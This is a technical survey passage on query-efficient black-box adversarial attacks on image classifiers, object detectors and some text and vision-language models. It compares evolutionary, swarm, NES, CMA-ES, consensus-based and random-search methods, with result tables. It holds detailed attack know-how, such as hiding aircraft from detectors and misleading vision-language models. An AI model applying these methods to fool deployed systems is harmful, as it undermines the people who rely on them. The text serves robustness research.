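Mosli and colleagues compare their untargeted AdversarialPSO results with GenAttack and report needing about a third of the queries on MNIST and ImageNet. But GenAttack was built for targeted attacks, and *ABCAttack* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2022) lists the same GenAttack figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 as targeted results. If that is correct, those figures should be compared with AdversarialPSO's targeted results. GenAttack then succeeds far more often on both datasets and uses about a fifth of the queries on CIFAR-10.

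### Abandoning a stagnant candidate

One-to-one replacement can waste queries on a candidate that never improves. In the one-pixel attack, one such candidate can use 100 queries.

Cao and colleagues limit this waste with an attack that uses the artificial bee colony algorithm, which is modelled on foraging bees that leave an exhausted food source. The attack keeps ten candidates and a counter for each.

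1. The attacker makes one challenger for each candidate. Some challengers start from the candidate itself and others from the best candidate found so far, and each moves by a random multiple of the difference between two members.
2. A challenger takes the candidate's place if its score is at least as good. The counter then returns to 1. Otherwise the counter goes up by 1.
3. Some candidates get a second challenger, which takes some of its values from near the best candidate. The printed selection probabilities add up to 1, so on average only one candidate per generation gets this extra attempt.
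4. If a counter exceeds 10, the attacker discards that candidate and puts a new one in its place, made by adding random noise to the original image.

A candidate that has just improved can thus fail ten times in a row before it is replaced. The attacker stores the best solution separately, so replacing a candidate never discards that solution. But improvements become rare late in a search, and ten failures may then be bad luck rather than a sign of a dead end. The replacement has to start again from close to the original image.

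At the start of an untargeted attack, eight of the first ten challengers start from their own candidates and two from the best candidate. As the best score improves, more challengers start from the best candidate. One-to-one replacement doesn't prevent that candidate's values from spreading, so new variety comes mainly from the fresh starts.

On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and test images that Mosli and colleagues had used, the bee-colony attack generally did better than AdversarialPSO. On CIFAR-10, its untargeted attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 330 queries, compared with 99.6% and 1,224 queries for AdversarialPSO. Its targeted attacks succeeded 82.3% of the time with 851 queries, compared with 71.97% and 6,512. On MNIST, its untargeted attacks needed slightly more queries than AdversarialPSO's (629 against 593) but fooled the network on every image. The bee-colony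 attack also kept to fixed perturbation limits. Cao and colleagues don't report a run without the abandonment rule, so how much the rule contributed is unknown.

### Replacement rules in 2025 and 2026

Some recent attacks keep the standard rule. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which describes a physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, uses ordinary personal and global bests. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule for differential evolution in an attack on object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image. The attacker places solid-colour patches on several aircraft in an aerial photograph so that the detector misses them all. Each candidate holds the patches for every aircraft, and its score is the sum of the detector's confidence in each aircraft, so a lower score is better.

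Under the usual rule, the attacker discards a child that helps with one aircraft but does worse overall, and so loses that improvement. Suppose the parent's confidences for three aircraft are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3, and the child's are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The child loses because its total is higher. Guo and colleagues then copy the child's patches for the first aircraft into the parent and query the result. If the aircraft don't affect one another, the total falls to 1.0 and the attacker keeps the mixture. Each losing child can require one extra query for every aircraft on which it did at least as well as its parent.

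Without any guidance on where to put the patches, this attack hid 71% to 95% of the aircraft from three detectors. An older attack, also based on differential evolution, hid 43% to 50%. The two attacks use different kinds of patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rule. The rule applies most naturally when each part of a candidate gets its own score, but a classifier's single answer doesn't provide separate scores.

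*Is Selection All You Need in Differential Evolution?* (2025), a paper on optimisation in general, disputes the claim that one-to-one replacement protects variety, arguing that a population of fixed size loses variety whenever a child replaces a parent. It proposes keeping every candidate and selecting only which ones to build on. This has some appeal for a query-limited attacker, because keeping a candidate whose score is already known uses memory but no queries. The attacker would still have to choose well among a growing number of poor candidates.

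In the broadest recent test, one-to-one replacement had no general advantage. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared a genetic algorithm with four versions of differential evolution on untargeted attacks that could change every pixel. Each method used 500 candidates, up to 500 generations and one software library's default settings. With a small penalty on the size of the change and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the genetic algorithm fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 97.4% of images and plain differential evolution on 74.0%. SHADE, a version of differential evolution that adjusts its own settings, reached 89.6%. At a limit of 0.1, the genetic algorithm and plain differential evolution were nearly equal, at 61.0% and 59.7%.

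Without the size penalty, plain differential evolution succeeded slightly more often than the genetic algorithm (59.7% against 57.1% for the limit of 0.2). But every success in those runs came in the first generation, before any child could replace a parent, so the replacement rule can't explain the difference. The percentages also change in steps of about 1.3 points, which suggests that the test used only 77 images. These attacks could alter the whole image, so the results may not carry over to one-pixel attacks, where the case for keeping scattered candidates is stronger.

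## Evolution strategies and consensus methods: averaging the candidates

In evolution strategies and consensus methods, the attacker uses even bad query results to decide where the whole search moves next, and need not accept any single candidate. In differential evolution, the attacker discards a child that loses to its parent and keeps only the fact that it lost.

The average is a new image that the attacker hasn't queried, so it may be worse than the best candidate, or even worse than the previous average. For example, if one good candidate raises a pixel by 0.05 and another lowers the same pixel by 0.05, their average leaves it unchanged.

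### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues brought natural evolution strategies (NES) to adversarial attacks. The attacker keeps one image μ, the centre, and makes N candidates by adding Gaussian noise:

$$z_i = \mu + \sigma\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here σ sets the spread of the candidates. Let F be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the target's probability. Instead of F at the centre, NES maximises the average of F over all the candidates that the attacker might draw:

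$$J(\mu) = \int F(z)\,\pi(z;\mu)\,dz,$$

where π is the Gaussian density around μ. Moving μ changes only the density, which the attacker knows completely, so the attacker can differentiate J without differentiating the network. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, which for this Gaussian is (z − μ)/σ², or δ/σ. Therefore

$$\nabla J(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\mu+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\right] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\mu+\sigma\delta_i)\,\delta_i.$$

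The sum weights each random step δ by its score. It approximates the gradient of F because, near the centre μ, F(μ + σδ) is approximately F(μ) + σ∇F(μ)·δ. When this is multiplied by δ and averaged, the first term vanishes because δ averages to zero, and the second becomes σ∇F(μ). Dividing by σ leaves ∇F(μ).

With few samples, the constant term doesn't average out. If F(μ) is 0.5 and σ is 0.001, the constant alone adds an error of about 70 to each value of a gradient estimated from 50 samples. Ilyas and colleagues remove it by drawing the noise in opposite pairs, u and −u. The constant then cancels, and each pair contributes the slope along u:

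$$\frac{F(\mu+\sigma u) - F(\mu-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u.$$

For example, suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (2, −1). The slope is 1 along the direction (1, 1) and 3 along (1, −1). The average of 1 × (1, 1) and 3 × (1, −1) is (2, −1), the exact gradient.

A real image has far more values than the attacker has pairs. With 25 pairs on a full-size Inception-v3 image, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is typically about 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a coarse perturbation of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, it is about 0.06. The attacker still makes progress because the errors point in random directions and partly cancel over many steps, while the small correct part accumulates.

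After each estimate, Ilyas and colleagues move every value of the image by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its estimated slope, and clip the result to the perturbation limit. A budget of L queries with N queries per estimate allows L/N such steps, so using more queries per estimate to get a better direction leaves fewer steps. The attack has no acceptance test, and the attacker takes each step whether or not it improves the score. Checking whether the new centre succeeds takes a further query.

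### CMA-ES: weighting by rank

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also moves a centre, but it uses only the order of the candidates. The attacker draws λ candidates (λ is the usual symbol for the population size here), ranks them from best to worst and moves the centre to a weighted mean of roughly the better half. The usual weight for rank i is proportional to

$$\log\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \log i,$$

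as long as this is positive. With five candidates, the first gets log 3, or 1.10, and the second gets log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. The third gets exactly zero, and the formula would be negative for the last two, so they also get no weight. Dividing by the total of 1.50 gives the two best candidates 0.73 and 0.27. If they change some pixel by +0.03 and −0.01, the centre's value moves by 0.73 × 0.03 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about +0.019.

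Larger populations spread the weight more widely. With 50 candidates, 25 have positive weights and the best gets about 14% of the total.

Like tournament selection, CMA-ES uses only the candidates' ranks, so one extreme score can't dominate the move. This also lets attackers adapt the method to classifiers that reveal only labels. But the worse half of the candidates affect the new centre only by being excluded from the average.

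CMA-ES also changes the shape of the cloud from which the attacker draws candidates. The covariance matrix C describes that shape. After each generation, the attacker mixes the old matrix with the steps that worked:

$$C \leftarrow (1-a-b)\,C + a\,pp^{\top} + b\sum_i w_i\,y_i y_i^{\top}.$$

Here y_i is the step from the old centre to a kept candidate, divided by the overall step size, w_i is that candidate's weight, and p is a running record of the centre's recent movement. The numbers a and b control how fast the matrix changes. If kept candidates repeatedly brighten two pixels together, the matrix entry for that pair grows, and later candidates tend to brighten both. A separate rule adjusts the overall step size.

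The matrix has one entry for every pair of values. For a full-size Inception-v3 image, that is 72 billion entries, or about 290 gigabytes in single precision. The attacker must also compute the matrix's square root to draw candidates. Many image attacks therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per value. The attacker can still learn that one pixel needs larger steps than another, but not that two pixels should move together.

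Using only the diagonal of the covariance matrix saves computing time but not necessarily queries. In *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) tested both the diagonal and the full matrix. They divided the image into square tiles and changed each tile as a unit, which made the full matrix small enough to use. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with their finer tiling, the attack failed on 0.8% of images with the full matrix and 1.3% with the diagonal. Mean query counts were nearly equal (630 and 623), but the diagonal had a lower median (191 against 259). Meunier and colleagues argue that the full matrix is better for attacks that need high precision when queries, rather than time, are limited.

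### Consensus-based optimisation

NES and CMA-ES draw a fresh set of candidates in every round. In consensus-based optimisation (CBO), a general search method introduced in 2017 that Roith and colleagues apply to attacks, the candidates persist and drift towards a shared point. That consensus point is a weighted mean of their positions:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i x_i \exp(-\alpha f(x_i))}{\sum_i \exp(-\alpha f(x_i))}.$$

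The attacker wants f to be low. In an untargeted attack, f is the margin with its sign reversed, so an image is adversarial when f is negative. Roith and colleagues define the margin in the usual way but incorrectly state that a negative margin means success. If the true class scores 0.6 and the strongest wrong class 0.3, their formula gives −0.3, yet the label is still correct. Success requires a positive margin. Their algorithm, as described, stops when the loss is negative, which is right for a loss that the attacker minimises, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the experiments.

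The number α determines how heavily better candidates count in the average. For example, three candidates with f equal to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 might change the same pixel by +0.04, −0.02 and −0.05, respectively.

| α | Weights, best candidate first | Pixel change at the consensus point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.23 | −0.002 |
| 10 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.002 | +0.033 |
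| 100 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | +0.040 |

With α at zero, the consensus point is the plain mean of the candidates, and with a large α it is practically the best one, so α covers the range from averaging to greedy selection. The weights are the same softmax as in GenAttack, with α in place of the inverse temperature. GenAttack uses them as probabilities for drawing two parents, while CBO uses them to average all the candidates.

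Each candidate then moves as follows, with a fresh random number ξ for every value in the image:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \gamma\,(x_i - c) + \sigma\sqrt{\gamma}\,(x_i - c)\,\xi.$$

The first change pulls the candidate towards the consensus point. Roith and colleagues set γ to 1.3, so without noise a candidate would overshoot that point by 30% of its original distance. The second change adds noise to each of the candidate's values in proportion to that value's distance from the consensus. Candidates far from the consensus point therefore search more widely, and the noise fades as they gather. If they all gather in a poor region, no noise remains to move them out of it.

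Roith and colleagues adjust α during the search to control how many candidates effectively share the weight. They also query only 10 of the 50 candidates at each step.

### Consensus hopping and the gradient theorems

Riedl, Klock and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient is All You Need?*, introduced a simplified version called consensus hopping, which makes CBO look much like NES. Every candidate jumps all the way to the consensus point and then receives noise of one fixed size σ. The attacker thus samples around c, computes a new weighted mean and samples around that:

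$$c \leftarrow c + \sigma\,\frac{\sum_i \exp(-\alpha f(c+\sigma\xi_i))\,\xi_i}{\sum_i \exp(-\alpha f(c+\sigma\xi_i))}.$$

NES weights each random step by its score, while consensus hopping uses an exponential of the score, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The consensus hopping weights are never negative, but bad samples still affect the result because when the samples on one side score badly, those on the opposite side dominate the mean. If αf varies little among the samples, the exponential is nearly linear and the two methods move in almost the same direction.

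Roith and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many samples and a smooth f, both methods take approximate gradient steps. For a step of size s, the update equals s times the gradient, in the improving direction, plus an error of order s^{3/2}, if the attacker narrows the spread of the samples along with the step. Cutting s to a quarter divides the gradient term by four and the bound on the error by eight. They also prove that, with suitably decreasing steps, the smallest gradient found so far tends to zero.

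The gradient can be zero even when the attack has failed, for example at a local optimum where every small change makes the margin worse but the true class still ranks first. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for image classifiers. The margin contains a maximum over classes, and most image networks have units that switch abruptly on or off, so f has kinks. The theorems also don't cover clipping to the perturbation limit.

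The largest gap concerns finite populations, which Roith and colleagues leave open because a proof would need good bounds on how much the gradient estimates vary from sample to sample. Riedl and colleagues give a finite-population result for CBO: with N candidates, the consensus point follows gradient steps with an error that includes a term proportional to 1/√N. Halving that term takes four times as many candidates, so an attacker who queries every candidate again each round can run only a quarter as many rounds within a fixed query budget.

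That result has little bearing on actual attacks. It requires α to grow at least in proportion to d log d, where d is the number of values in the perturbation. For a 50 by 50 colour perturbation, d log d is about 67,000, but α is only 10 in the hopping attacks of Roith and colleagues. Another error term has the same order as the gradient step.

*From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies* (Fornasier, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger theorem, about global rather than local optima. If f has a unique minimum and meets certain other conditions, consensus hopping with infinitely many samples and a large enough α converges exponentially fast from any starting point, and its limit approaches that minimum as α grows. This is compatible with the view of hopping as a local gradient method, because the theorem assumes infinitely many samples. An infinite Gaussian sample includes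 points arbitrarily far from the centre, and a large α gives nearly all the weight to the best of them, however rare. Fifty samples with a spread of 0.001 contain no distant points. When Roith and colleagues ran the methods on a standard two-dimensional test function with many local minima, NES and hopping both stopped in a poor one, while CBO found the best.

Haug's master's thesis, *Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization* (2026), shows that over a fixed number of rounds, finite-population hopping stays close to the ideal infinite-population version, with an error that again shrinks like 1/√N. Fornasier and colleagues combine such bounds with their theorem to obtain convergence with high probability for finite populations, but they caution that the constants will generally worsen with the dimension on the hardest problems. An attacker can't use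 these results to tell whether 50 candidates are enough for a particular image.

### Untargeted attacks on ImageNet

Roith and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 randomly sampled ImageNet test images and three networks. They set the ℓ∞ limit at 0.05 and the budget at 10,000 queries per image. They searched for coarse perturbations and stretched them to full size. NES, hopping and CBO all used 50 candidates and the margin as the objective. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median queries of the successful attacks.

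| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6%; 1,388; 1,072 | 0.2%; 1,044; 715 | 0.1%; 729; 154 |
| Consensus hopping | 1.6%; 1,390; 1,123 | 0.2%; 1,044; 715 | 0.1%; 730; 154 |
| CBO | 1.5%; 417; 120 | 0.1%; 250; 70 | 0.01%; 140; 10 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 2.8%; 533; 189 | 1.0%; 263; 95 | 0.1%; 174; 55 |
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 0.8%; 630; 259 | 0.0%; 270; 143 | 0.1%; 219; 107 |

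NES and hopping are almost identical, as the theory suggests. The design also made them similar, because they shared code, a step-size schedule and momentum, and both rescaled every gradient estimate to the same length. They differed only in the weights, and with samples so close to the centre, the exponential weights were probably almost linear in the score.

CBO needed a fifth to a third as many queries as NES on average, with slightly lower failure rates. CBO keeps its candidates spread out, and the attacker checks each one for success. Each round of NES or hopping takes 51 queries, 50 for the samples and one to test the new centre, so their median of 154 on VGG-16 corresponds to one initial query and three rounds. The weighting formula is unlikely to be the main reason for CBO's lower query counts, because hopping uses the same kind of weights and gained nothing from them.

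The CBO median of 10 on VGG-16 is the size of a single batch, so at least half of the successful attacks apparently ended with the first ten candidates, before any averaging. Meunier and colleagues had found that networks often misclassify an image after one random pattern of tiles at the same limit, and that Inception-v3 resists such patterns better than the other two networks. Part of the CBO advantage therefore comes from good random starting points, whereas NES starts from the unaltered image and has to move away from it step by step.

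The comparison with CMA-ES is less direct, because Roith and colleagues took those figures from Meunier and colleagues instead of running the attacks themselves. On Inception-v3, the row for diagonal CMA-ES comes from the coarser of two tilings, and the row for full-matrix CMA-ES comes from the finer one. Both attacks used the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the true class's probability. Meunier and colleagues also attacked only images the network classified correctly. If Roith and colleagues' random sample included images the network already misclassified, those would count as very quick successes.

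Meunier and colleagues also tested a margin objective, which is closer to the one used for CBO. With this objective and the finer tiling, full CMA-ES failed on 0.6% of the Inception-v3 images, with a mean of 491 queries and a median of 246. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, CBO averages about 560 queries per image and CMA-ES about 550, assuming that the reported CMA-ES mean covers only successes. CBO needs fewer queries to fool the typical image, but the two averages are practically equal.

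The ranking also depends on what the attacker may change. In one-pixel attacks, the successful changes are scattered. On 1,000 ImageNet images, CBO fooled Inception-v3 on 7.5%, differential evolution on 7.1%, NES on 2.5% and hopping on 2.4%. On AlexNet, CBO and differential evolution were again close (15.0% and 15.4%), while NES and hopping stayed below 2%. Keeping candidates in several places appears to matter more here than whether the attacker averages them.

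CBO did much worse when Roith and colleagues built perturbations from smooth wave patterns and limited their Euclidean length to 3. It fooled Inception-v3 on 19.6% of images, compared with 68.7% for NES. When they changed the noise so that each candidate varied one wave pattern at a time, CBO's success rate rose to 59.1%. CBO also lost its lead over NES in targeted attacks on Inception-v3. Roith and colleagues use a two-dimensional targeted example to suggest a possible reason. A weighted average of points inside the perturbation limit also lies inside it, so the consensus point pulls candidates away from the edge, where the only successful perturbations may be.

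## Whether a population repays the queries it costs

Genetic algorithms, swarms and averaging methods all use several queries before the attacker decides where to search next. An attacker who holds one candidate, and replaces it only when a variation improves the score, can decide after every query. Comparisons between the two approaches rarely change only the number of candidates, so the winning attack may have done better for another reason, such as better variations.

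### One query for each decision

The simplest single-candidate method is the (1+1) evolution strategy, which creates each variation by adding random noise to the current candidate. Meunier and colleagues count it among their best attacks, along with CMA-ES, and set the size of the noise by the one-fifth rule. The attacker increases the noise when more than a fifth of recent variations improve the score, because the noise is probably too small, and decreases it when fewer do.

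Random search uses the same accept step with other kinds of variation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, define it in a form equivalent to

$$x_{i+1} = \begin{cases} x_i + \delta & \text{if } L(x_i + \delta) < L(x_i), \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here δ is the random variation and L is the loss the attacker wants to lower. In untargeted attacks, L is the margin with its sign reversed. The attacker already knows L(x_i), so each decision takes one new query.

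Square Attack, the 2020 random search that QuEry Attack drew on, changes one square of the image at a time and keeps its candidate at the edge of the perturbation limit. Fu and colleagues use it as their only attack because it was the strongest score-based attack in BlackboxBench, a 2025 benchmark. With 2,500 queries per image and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack fooled an undefended WideResNet-50 on 98.4% of 1,000 ImageNet images and MaxViT-T, a newer network, on 84.9%.

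Sparse-RS is for attacks that may alter only k pixels, by any amount:

1. Pick k pixels at random and set each colour channel of each pixel to its minimum or maximum.
2. Swap some of these pixels for unaltered ones, and give the new pixels random extreme colours.
3. Query the result and keep the swap only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat from step 2, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images with k = 50, about 0.1% of the pixels, and a budget of 10,000 queries. After the attack, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of the images, including any it had misclassified before. The best gradient-estimating attack with the same budget reached 61.4%. Even an attack with direct access to the gradients reached only 89.6%, though under a slightly different rule that counts colour values instead of pixels.

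These results show that one candidate can be enough to search scattered pixels when the attacker may alter 50 of them. They don't show that Sparse-RS would beat differential evolution, because none of the attacks it was compared with evolved a population. When the attacker may alter only one pixel (k = 1), every swap replaces the entire perturbation, so nothing carries over between attempts and Sparse-RS becomes blind random search. A population can still refine a promising pixel and colour in that case.

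Deciding after every query helps most when improvements are common. Suppose a random variation is as likely to help as to hurt, and its effect on the score is normally distributed with standard deviation s. An attacker who tests one variation at a time and keeps the improvements gains about 0.4s per query, or 2.4s from six queries. An attacker who makes six variations of the same parent and keeps the best gains about 1.3s. With 50 queries, the first attacker gains about 20s and the second about 2.2s. An averaging attack loses less by waiting, because all 50 answers influence its next step.

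When improvements are rare, testing variations one at a time has almost no advantage over testing them as a generation. If one variation in a hundred helps, an attacker who tests six in turn makes 0.060 improvements on average, while one who tests a generation of six and keeps only the best makes 0.059. A population therefore wastes the most queries where improvements are common, which is early in a search and on images that are easy to attack.

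An attacker whose single candidate gets stuck can start again elsewhere, which provides some of a population's variety one candidate at a time. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS this way on MNIST, with five restarts of 10,000 queries each. On 100 images, it produced error rates of 55% and 51% against two unusually robust classifiers, compared with 29% and 28% for a competing attack with the same total of 50,000 queries.

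### What larger populations gain

Alzantot and colleagues varied GenAttack's population size on 20 images and counted the generations and queries until success. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries. Doubling the population saves queries only if it more than halves the number of generations, and it didn't. They chose a population of six to balance generations against queries. An attacker who only needs to limit queries might prefer an even smaller population.

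Attacks on text classifiers test the effect of the number of candidates more cleanly. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared methods that replace words with similar ones until the classifier errs, and gave each method the same permitted replacements. In greedy search, the attacker tries every permitted replacement for every unaltered word, keeps the best resulting text and repeats. Beam search differs only in the number of candidates, because the attacker keeps the best b texts instead of one.

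The table gives results for attacks on a BERT-based classifier, using replacement words from WordNet. Yelp reviews are much longer than the texts in the film-review set. The attacks had no query limit, but the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm stopped after at most 20 generations.

| Search method | Candidates held | Yelp: success | Yelp: average queries | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: average queries |
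|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by importance | 1 | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 1 | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search | 4 | 65.9% | 5,033 | 64.6% | 170 |
| Beam search | 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 60 | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 60 | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Extra candidates find attacks that greedy search misses, but they require many more queries. Keeping eight texts instead of one raised success on Yelp by 4.1 percentage points and took 6.5 times as many queries. On the film reviews, it raised success by 6.4 points and took 4.4 times as many queries.

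On Yelp, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse than greedy search while using more than five times as many queries. The particle swarm found the most attacks there, but used nearly 20 times as many queries as greedy search. Across almost all of their tests, Yoo and colleagues found that the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search with eight texts and had a success rate only 1.2% higher.

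The first row of the table is for a greedy search that uses fewer queries. The attacker deletes each word in turn to measure how much the score changes, ranks the words by that change, and then replaces them in order in a single pass through the text. Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods under limits of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on the film reviews. The one-pass search did best at small budgets, but ordinary greedy search and beam search overtook it at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. The pattern was less clear on a third dataset, made up of short sentence pairs, where ranking the words first didn't help enough to justify the extra queries.

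These results may not carry over to images. A word has a short list of replacements, so a greedy attacker can try them all and choose the best. An image has far too many possible changes to try them all, so a single-candidate attacker has to rely on random variations.

### Single candidates against populations on images

Su and colleagues compared one-pixel differential evolution with random search on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10. These are the untargeted success rates:

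| Network | Differential evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% |

It isn't clear how many queries random search and differential evolution each used. Su and colleagues write that random search tried 100 random changes per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Neither number fits their description of differential evolution, which allows about 40,000 queries per search. Each untargeted result comes from nine targeted searches, which together could use about 360,000 queries.

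If random search had only 100 tries, the comparison is weak evidence about evolution, because the first generation of differential evolution alone contains 400 random candidates. The figure of 80,000 would fit 100 rounds in which the attacker queries 400 parents and 400 children. But the VGG16 result is hard to reconcile with 80,000 random tries. VGG16 misclassified 14.55% of the Kaggle images before any attack, so if those images counted as successes, random search fooled almost none of the others. With 80,000 tries, it would have tested each of the 1,024 pixels in about 78 colours and should have found more of the attacks that differential evolution found.

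Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, set out to test whether a population helps. They compared the (1+1) strategy, NES and CMA-ES on ImageNet with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. All three methods searched coarse perturbations of 32 by 32 pixels. NES ran with a population of one, so only CMA-ES, with 25 candidates, actually held a population. These are the untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 at different ℓ∞ limits:

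| Perturbation limit | (1+1) strategy | NES, population of one | CMA-ES, population of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 95.25% | 98.94% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 70.68% | 89.83% | 99.87% |
| 0.03 | 48.61% | 71.01% | 99.60% |
| 0.01 | 22.13% | 35.70% | 83.53% |

The gap in success rate between the (1+1) strategy and CMA-ES is small at the loosest perturbation limit, where random noise alone often causes misclassification, and grows as the attack gets harder. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the (1+1) strategy succeeded on 6.22% of images and CMA-ES on 77.09%.

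On Inception-v3 at a limit of 0.05, CMA-ES succeeded on 98.91% of images and the (1+1) strategy on 69.52%. Successful attacks took 346 queries on average for CMA-ES and 114 for the (1+1) strategy, but the CMA-ES average includes many harder images. When each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are 451 for CMA-ES and 3,127 for the (1+1) strategy. The medians, which also include failures, are 53 and 32. With its single candidate, the (1+1) strategy was faster on the typical image but often failed on the difficult ones.

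Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population explored better, but say this needs further investigation. Unlike the (1+1) strategy, CMA-ES also learns which values to change together. A fairer test would give the (1+1) strategy the same learned covariance matrix.

The (1+1) strategy's settings may also have hurt its results. On ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.05, its successful attacks took 88.5 queries on average, so most of the 10,000 available queries apparently led to no further successes. The starting noise had a standard deviation of 1, so clipping it to 0.05 puts about 96% of the values at the limit from the start. If the attacker clips the image but keeps the unclipped values for the next variation, small steps leave most of the image unchanged. Few variations then improve the score, so the one-fifth rule makes the steps even smaller.

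The choice of variations can matter more than the number of candidates. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares a new attack, RIBA, with two single-candidate random searches, Square Attack and SimBA. In SimBA, the attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set and tries adding it to the image or subtracting it.

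A RIBA attacker keeps a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a population. It trains a small neural network on all past answers to predict the score of a new perturbation. After each query, it uses these predictions to adjust the distribution 120 times without further queries. Results from perturbations that scored badly remain useful throughout the search, whereas an accept-or-reject attacker discards them immediately.

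Krone and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They used all 9,498 test images that the network classified correctly.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on this same combination of network and dataset but used the suggested settings for the other attacks, which probably accounts for some of RIBA's lead. On ImageNet, the results were mixed. On Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median (31 queries against 66), but RIBA had the lower mean on the hardest 5% of images for each attack (2,069 against 2,779). On ViT-B/16, a transformer network, RIBA had the lower median (79 against 102) but the higher mean (311 against 204).

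Several papers report untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Means cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Tested by | Candidates held | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Krone and colleagues | 1 | 0.4% | 221 | 31 |
| SimBA | Krone and colleagues | 1 | 15.2% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| (1+1) strategy | Qiu and colleagues | 1 | 30.5% | 114 | 32 |
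| CMA-ES | Qiu and colleagues | 25 | 1.1% | 346 | 53 |
| CBO | Roith and colleagues | 50 | 1.5% | 417 | 120 |

The papers used different images and perturbation resolutions, so small differences between their results mean little. But the failure rates of the three single-candidate attacks range from 0.4% to 30.5%, a much wider spread than the gap between Square Attack and the two population-based attacks. In these results, a single-candidate attack can match or beat a population-based one, or fail far more often.

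Single-candidate search compares less favourably when both methods vary images in the same way. Nesmachnow and Toutouh's genetic algorithm found about a third more fooling images than their local search with the same mutation operator and number of evaluations. QuEry Attack, which builds its candidates from Square Attack's stripes and squares, only roughly matched Square Attack on ImageNet. However, QuEry Attack also penalises the size of the change, so the two attacks differed in more than the number of candidates.

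Krone and colleagues also tested RIBA on 200 CIFAR-10 images, varying how many perturbations the attacker queried at once before updating the distribution. With one at a time, the attack took 107 queries on average. With batches of eight, it took 24 rounds, or about 192 queries, and with batches of 64 it took 13 rounds, or about 832 queries. Like the GenAttack experiment, this suggests that larger groups need fewer rounds but more queries. Genetic algorithms also allow batching, although Krone and colleagues call it a unique feature of RIBA.

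*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also tests what evolutionary search adds. Its targets are models that answer questions about images with a yes-or-no probability, a choice, a score or a box. The attacker adds misleading text or marks, or rotates or distorts the image, and searches for the best settings. The search creates new settings by changing earlier ones, combining two earlier ones (recombination) or trying unexplored combinations. On Jev, the main target, it succeeded 50.75% of the time and took 7.2 queries per image on average. Without recombination and joint changes to pairs of settings, it succeeded 42.70% of the time and took 11.4 queries. But an attacker with one candidate can also change two settings together, so the population doesn't account for the whole difference.

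### When the scores are unreliable

The strongest argument for using a population is that scores may be unreliable. An attacker who accepts a candidate after one query relies entirely on that score. If a mediocre candidate gets a lucky score, the attacker keeps it and then rejects better candidates that get ordinary scores.

Suppose each reading of the target class's probability has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker tries 100 equally good variations and keeps the one with the highest reading. On average, that reading is about 0.125 too high. If the next variation's true probability is 0.05 higher, its reading beats the stored one only about 7% of the time. The attacker could query the current candidate again before each comparison, but that doubles the number of queries per comparison.

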